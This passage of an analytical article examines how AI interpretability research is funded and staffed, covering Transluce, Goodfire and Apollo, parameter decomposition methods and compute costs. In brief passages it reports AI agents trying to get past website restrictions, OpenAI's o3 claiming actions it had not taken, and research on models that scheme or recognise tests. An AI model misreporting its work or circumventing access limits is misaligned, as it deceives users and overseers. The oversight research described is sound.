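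Docent analyzes text, not activations, so it is not an interpretability tool in the narrow sense. If an agent recognizes a test but doesn't write this down, Docent can't detect it, though a probe might. Unlike Goodfire's monitor, Docent works equally well on closed and open-weight models, because the user needs only the transcripts.

By the time of its appeal, Transluce counted more than 25 organizations among Docent's users. They included Anthropic and Google DeepMind, government evaluators, nonprofits that test AI models, two universities and the investment firm Bridgewater Associates. Anthropic used Docent to examine Claude 4 before release. The maintainers of SWE-bench, a well-known test of programming ability, have built Docent into their benchmark.

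It is less clear what users pay for. Docent is in public alpha, an early version open to everyone, according to Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026). On the product page, Transluce invites people to start within minutes and lists no prices. Transluce earns 20 percent of its funding and doesn't break that share down, but it mentions working as a contractor for the EU AI Office, which oversees the most capable models under European law. Paid versions of Docent for large users may account for some of the rest.

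### What customers might change

Customers can divert a nonprofit from its mission even if they don't ask for favourable results. An investment firm that relies on Docent will want reliable software, private storage and customer support. Engineers who provide these have less time to study why chatbots encourage self-harm.

Transluce's marketing of Docent shows some signs of this pull. It recommends the tool for monitoring training and for improving agents that companies already sell. The comparison of the two Codex models would help a developer build a better coding agent at least as much as it would help anyone oversee one.

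Transluce wants its earned revenue to grow into "a sustainable business" and says donations give it time to get there. In the long run, it expects donations to subsidize public-interest work, even when customers would prefer something else. This is sensible, but it requires donors to keep giving after the business succeeds, when many may decide that Transluce no longer needs their money. Transluce recognizes part of the danger, and lists building tools that people use but that do not improve anyone's understanding of AI among the ways it could fail.

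Transluce's customers so far do not appear to include the companies whose models it examines. It reports in its policy of 3 November 2026 that it received nothing directly from AI developers in 2025 and has never carried out a paid evaluation. So Anthropic and Google DeepMind evidently did not pay for Docent that year. The paying customers were presumably public bodies and businesses that use AI, which generally benefit when an evaluator finds faults.

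### Donors who work for the developers

The donations pose a harder problem for Transluce's independence. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, employees of Anthropic supplied 32 percent of its revenue in 2025 and employees of OpenAI another 6 percent, all from their personal wealth and without conditions. Even if revenue that year only matched the $6.9 million of 2024, Anthropic's employees would have given about $2.2 million, roughly twice what Anthropic itself reportedly invested in Goodfire.

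Anthropic employees who donate to Transluce don't necessarily share their employer's interests. Many of the company's staff joined because they worry about AI risk, and they may want outsiders to examine it closely. But their wealth is often largely in Anthropic shares, which could lose value if Transluce published a damaging report on one of the company's models. A crash in AI companies' valuations would also shrink the donations, just when Transluce's business customers might be cutting back.

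Transluce relies mainly on disclosure and recusal to protect its independence. It refuses money that would give a funder control over what it publishes or put a subject off limits. Each year it publishes the share of its revenue that comes from AI developers and their employees. When it releases findings about a model, it states whether the model's developer, the developer's immediate competitors or employees of any of these companies have funded Transluce. It discloses free computing credits in research that uses them. Staff with a significant financial interest in a developer, including through a spouse, may not evaluate that developer's models. Transluce holds no shares in developers.

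Recusal can address one researcher's conflict of interest, but it can't do much when 32 percent of the laboratory's income comes from people at one company, because everyone on the staff has a reason to want that income to continue. The disclosed figures don't show how many people gave this money, and they leave out donors who had left the company before they gave. These details matter more now that Transluce is among the outside groups piloting assessments inside OpenAI.

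Other nonprofits set different limits. FAR.AI, an AI safety laboratory in California, takes no more than 10 percent of its total revenue from for-profit AI developers, according to *We are committed to transparency*, its page of accounts and policies. The cap includes money from charities acting on a developer's behalf but does not mention employees' personal donations, so it may not apply to donations like those Transluce receives. FAR.AI also signs confidentiality agreements about unreleased models, but it has turned down contracts that restricted its right to publish.

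Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks trends in AI, reports in *Funders* that it keeps part of its reserves in semiconductor and AI stocks so that it will have more money if AI advances quickly and its work becomes more important. Transluce avoids such investments, but donations from people with AI shares expose it to the same market.

Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* provides for warning developers before publishing security vulnerabilities, which it defines as reproducible flaws that attackers could soon exploit and that the developer can feasibly fix. Most of what Transluce finds belongs to a separate category, behavioural flaws, such as a model's tendency to deceive users. Transluce explicitly keeps the freedom to publish its research on flaws, partly to give developers a reason to fix them.

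Both policies follow AEF-1, the standard mentioned in the appeal. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators that, according to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs. Following the standard shows that Transluce has accepted public rules, but the body that wrote them is not independent of Transluce.

### What Transluce has published

Transluce lists 23 pieces of research from January 2025 to early November 2026, not counting two news items. The pieces are of clearly different kinds, but the list does not record which came with code.

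Ten of them are written reports or position statements. Five describe AI agents that behaved suspiciously on the public internet, including some that used aggressive techniques to get data from US and Canadian government websites. Volunteers wrote three of these five. One volunteer found that agents running on Chinese models and on xAI's Grok 4.5 had tried to get past website restrictions while working on benchmark tasks, although the evidence did not show that any had succeeded. Another report found that OpenAI's o3 model, which Transluce tested before its release, persistently claimed to have taken actions that it had not taken. The other four mostly set out research plans or advice for evaluators.

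The remaining thirteen are research studies, which other researchers can extend more easily if they have the code. Eight concern behaviour, such as how to make a model reveal harmful tendencies or predict the effects of further training. Only five examine what happens inside models, and four of those appeared in November and December 2025. Those four include a paper on finding circuits among ordinary neurons, without sparse autoencoders, and one on training models to explain their own computations. The fifth, from 2026, extends a method for interpreting activations to models with a trillion parameters.

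Docent and its later addition, analysis plans, are Transluce's clearest examples of products not built around a research paper. Transluce has released less data, and in mid-2026 it had no public datasets on Hugging Face, where researchers usually share them. Its most widely used component, a set of plain-language neuron descriptions from its launch in 2024, had more than 12,000 downloads by the end of 2025.

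At its launch, Transluce promised open-source tools that the research community could build on. Much of its work since then is less reusable than promised, but a company would struggle to sell some of it. No developer would pay for an investigation into its own agents' behaviour on government websites, and Goodfire would take a risk by publishing one about a potential customer.

### Grants and the people who give them

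Besides individual donors, Transluce's *Our Purpose* names two institutional supporters, Schmidt Sciences and Halcyon Futures. Schmidt Sciences also awards interpretability grants through open competitions. In 2026 it offered between $300,000 and $1 million for projects lasting one to three years, according to *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)*, a listing on an effective altruism website. It wanted new ways to detect and reduce deception by language models. Applicants could also ask for computing power and help from software engineers.

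Such a grant suits a university group with a few students. At a laboratory that pays San Francisco salaries, $1 million over three years would cover roughly one researcher. Transluce would need eleven maximum-size grants, each spent within a year, to reach its target. Each grant would also tie staff to a particular project.

Grants for general support can be far larger. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy, gave Epoch AI $22.7 million in a single payment in October 2026. That is twice what Transluce hoped to raise from all its donors in a year, and nearly as much as the $25.1 million Coefficient Giving had previously given Epoch AI in total. Epoch AI does not do interpretability, and the money may have to last several years. Even this grant is only about 15 percent as large as Goodfire's latest venture round.

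New organizations can also raise substantial sums. NDTV Profit's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid To Prevent Rogue Models* reports that Sampura Research, a nonprofit that wants to combine human and AI judgement in overseeing models, had raised $6.5 million in 2026 and had pledges for another $4.2 million. It started with about as much as Transluce had in 2024.

Transluce is mid-sized among established nonprofits. At its 2024 rate, it would have spent about $2.9 million over a full year. METR, which measures what AI agents can do on their own, spent $8.2 million in 2024 and had revenue of $13.6 million, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. FAR.AI, which works on interpretability, robustness and deception, announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* that it would grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year. EleutherAI,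 a nonprofit that grew out of an online chat group, is harder to compare by budget because unpaid volunteers have done much of its research.

Donors and investors in this field are sometimes the same people. Eric Schmidt, whose philanthropy Schmidt Sciences supports Transluce, has also invested in Goodfire.

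## How grant-funded researchers moved into companies

Researchers also move between donor-funded and investor-funded work. Jessica Rumbelow used a charitable grant to start an interpretability company. Tom McGrath received a small donation for open research shortly before he co-founded Goodfire. Lee Sharkey and two colleagues left a nonprofit for Goodfire after the nonprofit decided to focus on other work.

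### Rumbelow and McGrath

Jessica Rumbelow received a $195,000 grant in April 2023 to start an interpretability research organization. She planned to automate interpretability methods so that they would work on many kinds of model, and then to fund long-term research through commercial applications, according to *Jessica Rumbelow*, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund's short record of the grant. The organization became Leap Laboratories, an AI startup.

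The donors therefore knew from the start that they might be funding a business. If Leap became valuable, its owners would gain, and the fund would have only whatever research Leap produced. The grant was also too small to pay one researcher for a year at the bottom of Transluce's advertised salary range.

McGrath's grant was much smaller. He asked donors on Manifund for $10,000 for a project called *Train great open-source sparse autoencoders* and raised $4,025, all but $25 of it from Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. The request probably dates from May 2024, since Nanda's comments on it mention training methods that Anthropic had published that April. McGrath was supporting himself and wanted the money only for computing power. He planned to compare competing ways of training sparse autoencoders, publish the best settings, and release autoencoders for GPT-2 small and then for models with about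 1 billion and 8 billion parameters.

Nanda gave less than half the target partly because his own team also hoped to release open autoencoders, and he did not want to fund duplicate work. When Austin Chen, who approved the grant for Manifund, said he was surprised that McGrath had not asked for a salary, Nanda offered to fund one, so McGrath does not seem to have lacked donors willing to pay him.

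By then McGrath was probably planning a company. According to Contrary Research, he left Google in March 2024 for South Park Commons, a community for technologists deciding what to do next, and set out to make interpretability "useful" by starting a business. South Park Commons later invested in Goodfire.

McGrath's Manifund page gives no results, and a donor's request there for an update has no reply. In January 2025, however, his new company, Goodfire, gave away something close to what he had promised. *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* offered the autoencoders behind Ember, Goodfire's commercial product. The larger Llama model has almost nine times as many parameters as the largest in McGrath's plan. But Nanda had been most attracted by a rigorous comparison of training methods, which finished autoencoders do not provide.

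### From Apollo to Goodfire

Sharkey, the lead author of the review of open problems in interpretability, worked at the AI safety startup Conjecture, according to MATS's *Lee Sharkey, Lucius Bushnaq*. He then co-founded the nonprofit Apollo Research in 2023 and later returned to a company.

He moved to Goodfire in the first half of 2025. He was still publishing under Apollo's name in January, but by 3 June, when Filan (2025) interviewed him in episode 41 of the podcast AXRP, he was a Goodfire researcher who had "recently left" Apollo. Dan Braun and Lucius Bushnaq, who had worked with him on interpretability at Apollo, also moved to Goodfire.

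Sharkey explained his move to Goodfire in The Cognitive Revolution's *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*. Apollo had decided to "double down" on evaluations, which test how models behave, and this left his interpretability team "a bit in the lurch". He said everyone agreed with the decision, and he stayed somewhat involved with Apollo. Goodfire was an obvious place to go because he had introduced McGrath to Eric Ho, its chief executive, before they founded the company. He and his colleagues could continue the same research there.

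Money came up only when the interviewer, Nathan Labenz, suggested that Goodfire's $50 million round must have added to its appeal, and that private capital could help the research grow in a way that Apollo's donations might not. Sharkey agreed completely. His agreement is weaker evidence than if he had brought up money himself, but it is plausible because his research needs a lot of computing power.

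The team's last paper at Apollo had two other authors, Jake Mendel and Stefan Heimersheim. Mendel had already left for Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, in November 2024, according to its page *Jake Mendel*. He still works there. Heimersheim went to FAR.AI, a nonprofit, and stayed until February 2026. His FAR.AI profile, *Stefan Heimersheim*, now lists Google DeepMind as his employer.

### What parameter decomposition is

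The Apollo team worked on parameter decomposition, and Sharkey, Braun and Bushnaq continued that work at Goodfire. The people and the research question stayed largely the same, so comparing the two periods is an unusually direct way to see what changes when researchers move from a nonprofit to a company.

Parameter decomposition breaks up a network's weights, which determine how one layer's activations turn into the next layer's. Sharkey had done early work on sparse autoencoders, which break up the activations themselves, but had become dissatisfied with them. He told Filan that the features for Einstein and Munich, for instance, tend to point in similar directions. He suspects this is because the network later performs some of the same "German" computation on both. A list of separate features leaves out that shared computation.

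Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues set out the first version of the method while at Apollo, in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). They treat all of a network's weights as one long list of numbers and look for other lists, called components, that add up to it. Since a list can be split in endless ways, they add two conditions. The network should need as few components as possible for any one input, and each component should be simple. For example, the fact that the sky is blue may be stored across many neurons and several layers. If one component contains that fact, removing the component should leave the network's answers to unrelated questions unchanged.

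Braun and colleagues called their method for finding the components Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD). They estimated how much each component contributed to the network's output on a given input, ran the network again with only the most influential components, and adjusted those until they reproduced the original output. APD worked on three toy models, tiny networks whose correct decomposition the researchers knew in advance. But each component took as much memory as the whole network. The researchers also had to guess how many components an input would use, and a bad guess gave poor results.

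Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made the method much cheaper. They split each matrix of weights, *W*, into small pieces:

*W* ≈ *U*₁*V*₁ᵀ + *U*₂*V*₂ᵀ + *U*₃*V*₃ᵀ + …

Each *U* and *V* is a single list of numbers, so a piece takes up far less memory than a copy of the network. The piece measures how far the incoming activations point in the direction *V* and adds the direction *U* to the output in proportion.

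To find out which pieces an input needs, they train small additional networks to give each piece an importance *g* between 0 and 1. They then multiply the piece by

*m* = *g* + (1 − *g*)*r*

where *r* is a random number between 0 and 1. If *g* is 1, *m* is always 1 and the piece stays intact. If *g* is 0, *m* can be anything from 0 to 1, so the network has to give the same answer whether the piece is present, missing or half there. Training pushes every *g* towards 0, and a piece keeps a high score only if removing it changes the output.

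The third version, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), fixes a weakness in this test, which is that random removals rarely include the most damaging combination. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) found that a decomposition could pass the random test and still fail under deliberately chosen removals, with output worse than random guessing. They therefore used an optimizer to search for the values of *r* that do the most harm, and trained the pieces to withstand them. Because the optimizer could otherwise exploit harmless noise in a single input, they required it to find removals that do damage across many inputs at once.

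### What changed after the move

| Paper | Date | Authors | Networks decomposed | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braun and colleagues | January 2025 | Five, under Apollo's name | Three toy models | Public |
| Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey | June 2025 | Three, under Goodfire's name | The same toy models and two harder ones | Public |
| Bushnaq and colleagues | April 2026 | Four at Goodfire, three at MATS, one independent | A language model with 67 million parameters | Public |

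The June 2025 paper bears Goodfire's name, though Bushnaq and Braun worked on it mainly while at Apollo, according to a footnote. The change that removed the worst of the memory problem therefore came largely from a nonprofit, and the paper is weak evidence of what Goodfire's money made possible.

The 2026 paper is a better test because it applies the method to a real language model instead of toy models, though a very small one with four layers. The Llama 3.3 70B model that Goodfire offered through Ember has about a thousand times as many parameters. The researchers identified pieces of the small model that do recognizable jobs, including some that work across several attention heads, the units that move information between words. They also rewrote by hand the part of the model involved in predicting emotions. They compared the pieces with features from transcoders, which are networks trained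 to imitate a layer using a few active features at a time. In that comparison, the pieces were about as easy to interpret and less likely to split one concept into several.

The approach still needs a lot of computing power. Based on the dimensions Bushnaq and colleagues published, the network that predicts each piece's importance has over 400 million parameters, about six times as many as the model it helps to explain. When Sharkey spoke to Filan in 2025, he guessed that a scalable method was between three months and three years away. The 2026 paper is clear progress towards one, but Goodfire has not yet shown that the method works on models as large as those its customers use.

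Goodfire employed four of this paper's authors, compared with the five Apollo had employed on the first paper. One of the four, Oliver Clive-Griffin, had not co-written the Apollo paper. He shared responsibility for the code with Braun and built most of the interactive figures. Small research groups often struggle to pay for this kind of engineering.

The other half of the authors came from outside the company. Linda Linsefors, the independent researcher, had a grant from Coefficient Giving. Three were at MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors and depends largely on donations. So charitable money helped pay for Goodfire's paper, and anyone can use the result. This is reasonable for donors as long as the company keeps publishing.

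Publication did not become more restricted after the move. Goodfire released the code for both papers, as Apollo had for the first. That may be because parameter decomposition isn't yet useful enough to sell. Goodfire's openness will face a better test if the method starts to work on commercial models.

We also cannot know how quickly the same researchers would have progressed at Apollo, where they would have had another year to work on the problem but perhaps less computing power and no team.

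### Apollo becomes a company

Apollo also became a company within about a year of Sharkey's departure. It had operated under a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives donations and handles legal and financial matters for a project without its own charity. In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving the sponsor and becoming a public benefit corporation, the same legal form as Goodfire. It had publicly mentioned this possibility when it started in 2023.

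Apollo became a company mainly to meet demand. It said the market for its evaluations and safety research was growing quickly and would be hard for a nonprofit to serve at scale. It also planned to sell software built by a separate product team, starting with tools for monitoring AI agents that write code. To pay for this, Apollo raised a first venture round led by the investment firm 50Y. Juniper Ventures, which also invested in that round, took part in Goodfire's $150 million round a few weeks later.

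Donors had already paid for the intellectual property that Apollo wanted to keep after the change. Apollo hired an outside firm to value it, and the new company bought it from the nonprofit at that price. The nonprofit is supposed to spend its remaining money on its original mission, for instance by supporting other evaluators. A sale at a fair price protects the charity's assets in principle, but the reputation and working relationships that Apollo built with donations are harder to price. Much of their value probably went to the company along with the staff.

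Apollo also reserved two seats on its future six-member board for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. Daniel Kokotajlo, known for his forecasts of rapid AI progress, took the first of these seats. The board currently has three members, so a single director can object to a decision but can't block it unless the company's charter gives that director a veto.

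Philanthropy still pays for part of Apollo's research and governance work. In *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), Apollo Research said its research had shifted from testing models for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, to studying how scheming arises. It had three people in a new San Francisco office and wanted more than ten by the end of the year.

Other organizations may follow Apollo's route. Luthien, another AI safety organization that is becoming a public benefit corporation, lists the main features of Apollo's transition as a reference for its own. So far, Luthien's protections for its mission look weaker than Apollo's. Its charter allows for a director chosen by an outside guardian of the mission, but Luthien has postponed the appointment without setting a deadline. Meanwhile, its founders hold shares with seven times the normal voting rights, so the mission depends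 heavily on the founders.

Apollo's conversion complicates any comparison between the lab Sharkey left and the one he joined, because his team would have been working for a venture-backed company by early 2026 even if it had stayed.

### Salary and equity

Moving to a company can change a researcher's salary and add equity, usually as options to buy shares. Nonprofit salaries aren't necessarily low. Transluce has advertised a range of $250,000 to $500,000, and its first tax return is consistent with the lower part of that range. If everything Transluce spent in 2024, apart from information technology costs, went on its seven employees, and all seven worked the full seven months, each would have cost just under $300,000 a year. The real average could be lower, because some of the money went on other things, or higher, because some employees probably started later.

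Other nonprofit groups have far less to spend. Open Philanthropy recommended $737,000 over two years for the Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group, which Atticus Geiger leads. That is $368,500 a year for research, free course materials and a mentoring programme, less than Transluce might pay one senior researcher. For grant-funded interpretability researchers, a job at Transluce could be as big a step up as a job at a company.

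Equity is harder for a nonprofit to match. At Anthropic, it has made some employees wealthy enough to become major donors to Transluce.

An invented example shows how much equity at Goodfire could be worth. A researcher joins just after the February 2026 round and receives options on 0.1 percent of the company, earned in equal parts over four years. The options let the researcher buy ordinary shares at 30 percent of the price investors just paid, because ordinary shares are worth less without the investors' special rights. Buying all the shares would cost $375,000. The table shows the gain before tax if ordinary shares were eventually worth as much as the investors' shares.

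| Value of Goodfire | Researcher's share | Value of shares | Gain after paying $375,000 | Gain per year worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.25 billion | 0.1% | $1.25 million | $875,000 | about $219,000 |
| $5 billion, no new shares issued | 0.1% | $5 million | $4.63 million | about $1.16 million |
| $5 billion, after new rounds | 0.08% | $4 million | $3.63 million | about $906,000 |

The last row assumes that Goodfire sells more shares before it reaches $5 billion, which reduces the researcher's portion by a fifth.

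At the February valuation, Goodfire could offer this researcher a $250,000 salary in a package worth about $469,000 a year on paper, close to the top of Transluce's range. At the price OpenAI reportedly proposed, the package would be worth far more than any nonprofit salary.

But the researcher may have no way to turn the options into cash until somebody buys the company or it lists on a stock exchange. If Goodfire were sold for $300 million, the shares would be worth less than the price of exercising the options, so the researcher would get nothing. Even a sale at $5 billion in the summer of 2026 might not have paid out immediately, because employees typically have to stay a year before they earn any options, and buyers often replace unearned ones with payments that depend on staying longer.

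Researchers who joined Goodfire before its February funding round stood to gain more from the same percentage stake, because the shares were much cheaper then. Sharkey, Braun and Bushnaq joined in the first half of 2025, but the size of any equity grants they received is not public.

### Whether companies drain nonprofits

The Apollo paper appears to support the complaint that companies drain nonprofits of researchers. It had five authors, and none of them now does interpretability research at a nonprofit. Three went to Goodfire, one to Google DeepMind by way of FAR.AI, and one to a funder.

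However, Apollo had already chosen to concentrate on evaluations when the team moved to Goodfire, which gave the researchers a place to continue their interpretability work. Heimersheim's move from FAR.AI to Google DeepMind is a clearer example of a company drawing a researcher away from a nonprofit, because FAR.AI still does interpretability. It also suggests that nonprofits may be more at risk of losing researchers to the large developers than to startups such as Goodfire.

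Goodfire also recruits from large developers, and says its team includes founding members of the interpretability efforts at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, along with professors on leave. When a researcher leaves a developer for Goodfire, as McGrath did, nonprofits lose nobody, and the public may gain if the researcher can publish more freely. But when a professor leaves, a university group may lose its teacher as well as a researcher. Geiger, whose group received Open Philanthropy's grant, is the lead author of *The World Inside Neural Networks*, which Goodfire lists among its research for May 2026. He may have done that work as an employee or as an outside collaborator. If companies did hire such people full-time, the mentoring and free courses would be hardest to replace, because a company has little reason to pay for them.

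Defenders of the companies reply that the companies make the whole field larger. The history of parameter decomposition gives this some support. Sharkey and Bushnaq mentor newcomers through MATS, typically meeting them for an hour or two a week, and three MATS researchers became co-authors of the 2026 paper. People outside Goodfire have also built on the method. With funding from the Pivotal research fellowship, Casper L. Christensen worked on *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), which extends the method to small transformers, the network design behind most language models. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) combines the method with techniques for breaking up activations and reports better results on models deeper and larger than the one Goodfire had used.

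Most of this growth depends on published methods and code, which Apollo provided before Goodfire did. Goodfire's particular contribution was to keep experienced researchers working on the problem after Apollo stopped, which is valuable but doesn't help a nonprofit trying to fill a vacancy.

Another reply is that a nonprofit can win staff whom the top laboratories also want. The best example is Transluce, which nearly tripled its staff between 2024 and 2026. Grant Sanderson, who created the mathematics video channel 3Blue1Brown, recommends Transluce on the channel's recruiting site, 3b1b Talent. He was struck that its researchers had the skills that frontier developers look for but had chosen to work there because they believed that independent outsiders should audit AI models. His praise is partly advertising, since Transluce is one of the site's recruiting partners, but a developer can't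 easily attract people with that belief by offering higher pay.

Transluce has hired some of the researchers it competed for, but its hires don't show how many candidates turned it down. Its success in hiring also depends on paying salaries that most nonprofits can't afford.

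## What it costs to study a very large model

After salaries, computing power is probably the largest expense of an interpretability laboratory. In *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* (February 2026), three members of Goodfire's staff described how the company had recorded activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, and trained a sparse autoencoder on them. The paper gives the number of processors and their speed, but not their type or price. These figures allow a rough estimate of the cost, which is surprisingly low for the main run.

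### Running the model and recording its activations

Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K2 Thinking*, describes a model with 61 layers, each of which passes a list of 7,168 numbers to the next. Every layer but one contains 384 small subnetworks, called experts. The model sends each token to only eight of them, plus one that handles every token, so only 32 billion parameters are used for each token. This saves arithmetic but not memory, because all the experts have to be loaded. Even with most of the weights stored in four bits each, the model takes up at least 500 gigabytes. Goodfire split it across eight graphics processors (GPUs) in one machine.

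Goodfire wanted activations for 3 billion tokens, about half the length of English Wikipedia. Tens of millions of tokens can be enough for a small model, but a large one needs more because it represents more concepts and finer distinctions between them. At 100 tokens a second, the job would have taken almost a year, so Goodfire modified SGLang, an open-source program that companies use to run large models for many users at once.

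Language models process existing text much faster than they generate new text, because they can process all the tokens of an existing text together but have to generate new ones one at a time. Goodfire prepared its texts in advance, so Kimi only had to process them. The reported time excludes any time Kimi spent generating those texts.

SGLang is fast partly because it packs tokens from unrelated texts into one batch and cuts long texts into pieces. It also gives each GPU a slice of every layer, so no GPU has a layer's complete result until they combine their work. Goodfire copied the activations just after this step so that it didn't have to assemble them from eight parts.

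GPUs produce activations faster than a disk can reliably store them, so waiting for the disk would have slowed the model. Goodfire's program first copied the activations to a reserved area of GPU memory, which is fast. A separate process moved them to main memory while the model kept reading, and another compressed them and wrote them to disk. The program also had to undo SGLang's rearrangement by separating the texts, rejoining the pieces and labelling each list of numbers with its text and position. Researchers need those labels to look up the words that activate a feature, which is how features are usually named.

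Each machine processed 14,000 tokens a second. Ten machines, with 80 GPUs in all, finished in six hours. Goodfire estimates that a simpler program would have taken almost a week on the same hardware.

### What the run probably cost

Six hours on 80 GPUs is 480 GPU-hours. At a rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, the run would have cost about $1,400, and even at $10, less than $5,000. A week on the same machines would cost about $40,000 at $3 per GPU-hour.

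The engineering probably cost more than the run. One engineer at the bottom of Transluce's advertised salary range costs almost $5,000 a week. Goodfire also had to pay for failed attempts, storage and training the autoencoder, none of which it reports separately.

The computation needed to train the autoencoder depends on how many features it has, which Goodfire doesn't report either. By the usual rules of thumb, training one with 65,000 features would take roughly a tenth as much computation as running Kimi on the same tokens, and training one with a million features would take more than running Kimi.

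Goodfire used the finished autoencoder to steer Kimi, raising or lowering features while the model reasoned through a coding problem. The company shows examples but gives no score for how accurately the autoencoder reproduces Kimi's activations. Goodfire had approached this scale before in *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*, where it released two autoencoders for DeepSeek's R1, which has 671 billion parameters.

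### Storing the activations

Goodfire recorded only one of Kimi's 61 layers. The storage needed for a set of activations is

bytes = tokens × layers × width × bytes per number

For 1 billion tokens and all of Kimi's layers, at the usual two bytes per number, this gives

1,000,000,000 × 61 × 7,168 × 2 ≈ 875 terabytes

The formula also fits Goodfire's figures. It gives 43 terabytes for 3 billion tokens and one layer, and Goodfire reports about 33 terabytes after compression.

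The table compares several choices, assuming storage costs $20 per terabyte per month. Its last row uses the dimensions of a much smaller experiment in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), which took activations from one layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B.

| Model | Tokens | Layers | Size before compression | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1 billion | 61 | 875 TB | $17,500 |
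| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1 billion | 4 | 57 TB | $1,150 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1 billion | 1 | 14 TB | $290 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Goodfire's run) | 3 billion | 1 | 43 TB | $860 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 500 million | 1 | 2.3 TB | $46 |

Recording fewer layers also makes the data easier to move. At Goodfire's speed, recording one layer produces about 0.2 gigabytes a second on each machine. Recording all 61 would produce about 12 gigabytes a second, which would strain even fast drives. But a researcher can miss a computation in the unrecorded layers.

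Another way to save storage is to keep no activations at all. *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders*, the documentation for a library from EleutherAI, describes computing activations when the autoencoder needs them and then discarding them. The model then has to process all the text again each time the researcher tries new training settings. Each rerun on Kimi would cost about $1,400 at the assumed GPU price, compared with about $660 to keep Goodfire's compressed file for a month. Storing the activations is therefore cheaper for a single layer if the researcher expects to reuse them soon. For all 61 layers and 3 billion tokens, storage would cost about $52,000 a month, so recomputing makes more sense.

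### What Google DeepMind could spend

Google DeepMind stored 110 petabytes of data to make Gemma Scope 2, which is 126 times the 875 terabytes in the Kimi calculation, although the largest Gemma 3 model has only 27 billion parameters. Storing that much would cost $2.2 million a month at the assumed price. Google probably paid less, because it has its own data centres and may not have kept all the data at once.

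The total is so large because the release covers every layer of five sizes of Gemma 3. Google DeepMind trained autoencoders at three places in each layer and adapted each autoencoder to the chat version of the model. It also trained transcoders for every layer. At four depths in each model, it provided a wider choice of components, including autoencoders with about a million features.

Even Google DeepMind economized on components that span several layers, which researchers use to follow a computation through a model. The number of parameters in such a component grows with the square of the number of layers, so going from four layers to sixty, with the same number of features per layer, would multiply it by 225. Google DeepMind limited its crosscoders to four layers of each model and trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models. It also saved training time by starting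 from the finished single-layer components.

Outside researchers don't need the 110 petabytes. The trained components have just over a trillion parameters in total, which would take up about 4 terabytes at four bytes per parameter. Neuronpedia, a website where people can browse features without running a model, holds a little over 5 terabytes of data from many research teams.

Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says the team has deprioritized fundamental research on sparse autoencoders, which may make a third release less likely. It also advises people who trace circuits to consider the smaller sets of features, because the computing power needed can become very large.

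### What nonprofits can spend

Transluce planned to increase its computing budget tenfold but did not say what the starting budget was. The money was to come from the $6.6 million for scaling up research, which also had to cover hiring. In 2024 its spending on information technology ran at about $830,000 a year. Ten times that would be $8.3 million, more than the whole $6.6 million. Transluce therefore probably either had a computing budget much smaller than $830,000 a year or was counting on free or discounted computing.

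In July 2026, Coefficient Giving gave another nonprofit, Epoch AI, $600,000 specifically for computing, which gives a clearer idea of what donors will pay. At $3 per GPU-hour, that would buy 200,000 GPU-hours, enough for more than 400 runs like Goodfire's or for running 23 GPUs all year. The same sum would cover storing 110 petabytes for only eight days.

A nonprofit with a grant of this size could afford to study one layer of a trillion-parameter model many times over, but not to produce anything like Gemma Scope 2 for a model as large as Kimi. Goodfire could match the grant with 0.4 percent of its latest funding round, and it already has the engineers to use the money well. Some projects need no computing budget of their own, for instance when a developer such as OpenAI supplies the computing for an assessment of its models.

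### Which research needs this scale

Researchers need billions of tokens to build a broad catalogue of a large model's features when they don't know in advance what they are looking for. Training a probe for one known property takes far fewer. Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 labelled texts of 1,000 tokens each and wants one list of activations from each. At Goodfire's speed, one machine could process the texts in about 12 minutes, and the activations would take up 143 megabytes. Even for Kimi, the probe has only 7,169 adjustable numbers, but the laboratory still needs a machine that can hold the whole model.

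Size also matters when the question is about one particular model. Someone who wants to know whether Kimi hides its intentions has to study Kimi, since a smaller model could behave differently. But researchers can start most new methods on small models, as they did with parameter decomposition. Those comparing ways of training autoencoders can also work on a single layer of a small model, often with Google's free components as a reference.

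### Tracing circuits through ordinary neurons

Transluce found a way to identify circuits, an expensive kind of research, without training any extra components. A circuit is the set of units inside a model, and the connections between them, that produce a particular behaviour. Most researchers had assumed that individual neurons were too muddled to serve as the units, so they first trained autoencoders or transcoders to provide them. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested this assumption on Llama 3.1 8B.

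They began with subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is", and after "The parent" it should prefer "is". For each of four sentence types, they used 300 pairs of sentences to find the neurons that mattered and 40 other pairs to test them. The score *m* measures how strongly the model prefers the correct verb. To test a circuit, they fixed every neuron outside it at its average activation and calculated

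faithfulness = (*m* of circuit − *m* of nothing) / (*m* of full model − *m* of nothing)

Here "nothing" means the model with all its neurons fixed. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit alone produces the full preference for the correct verb. The researchers also ran the opposite test, fixing only the circuit's neurons and hoping for a result of 0.

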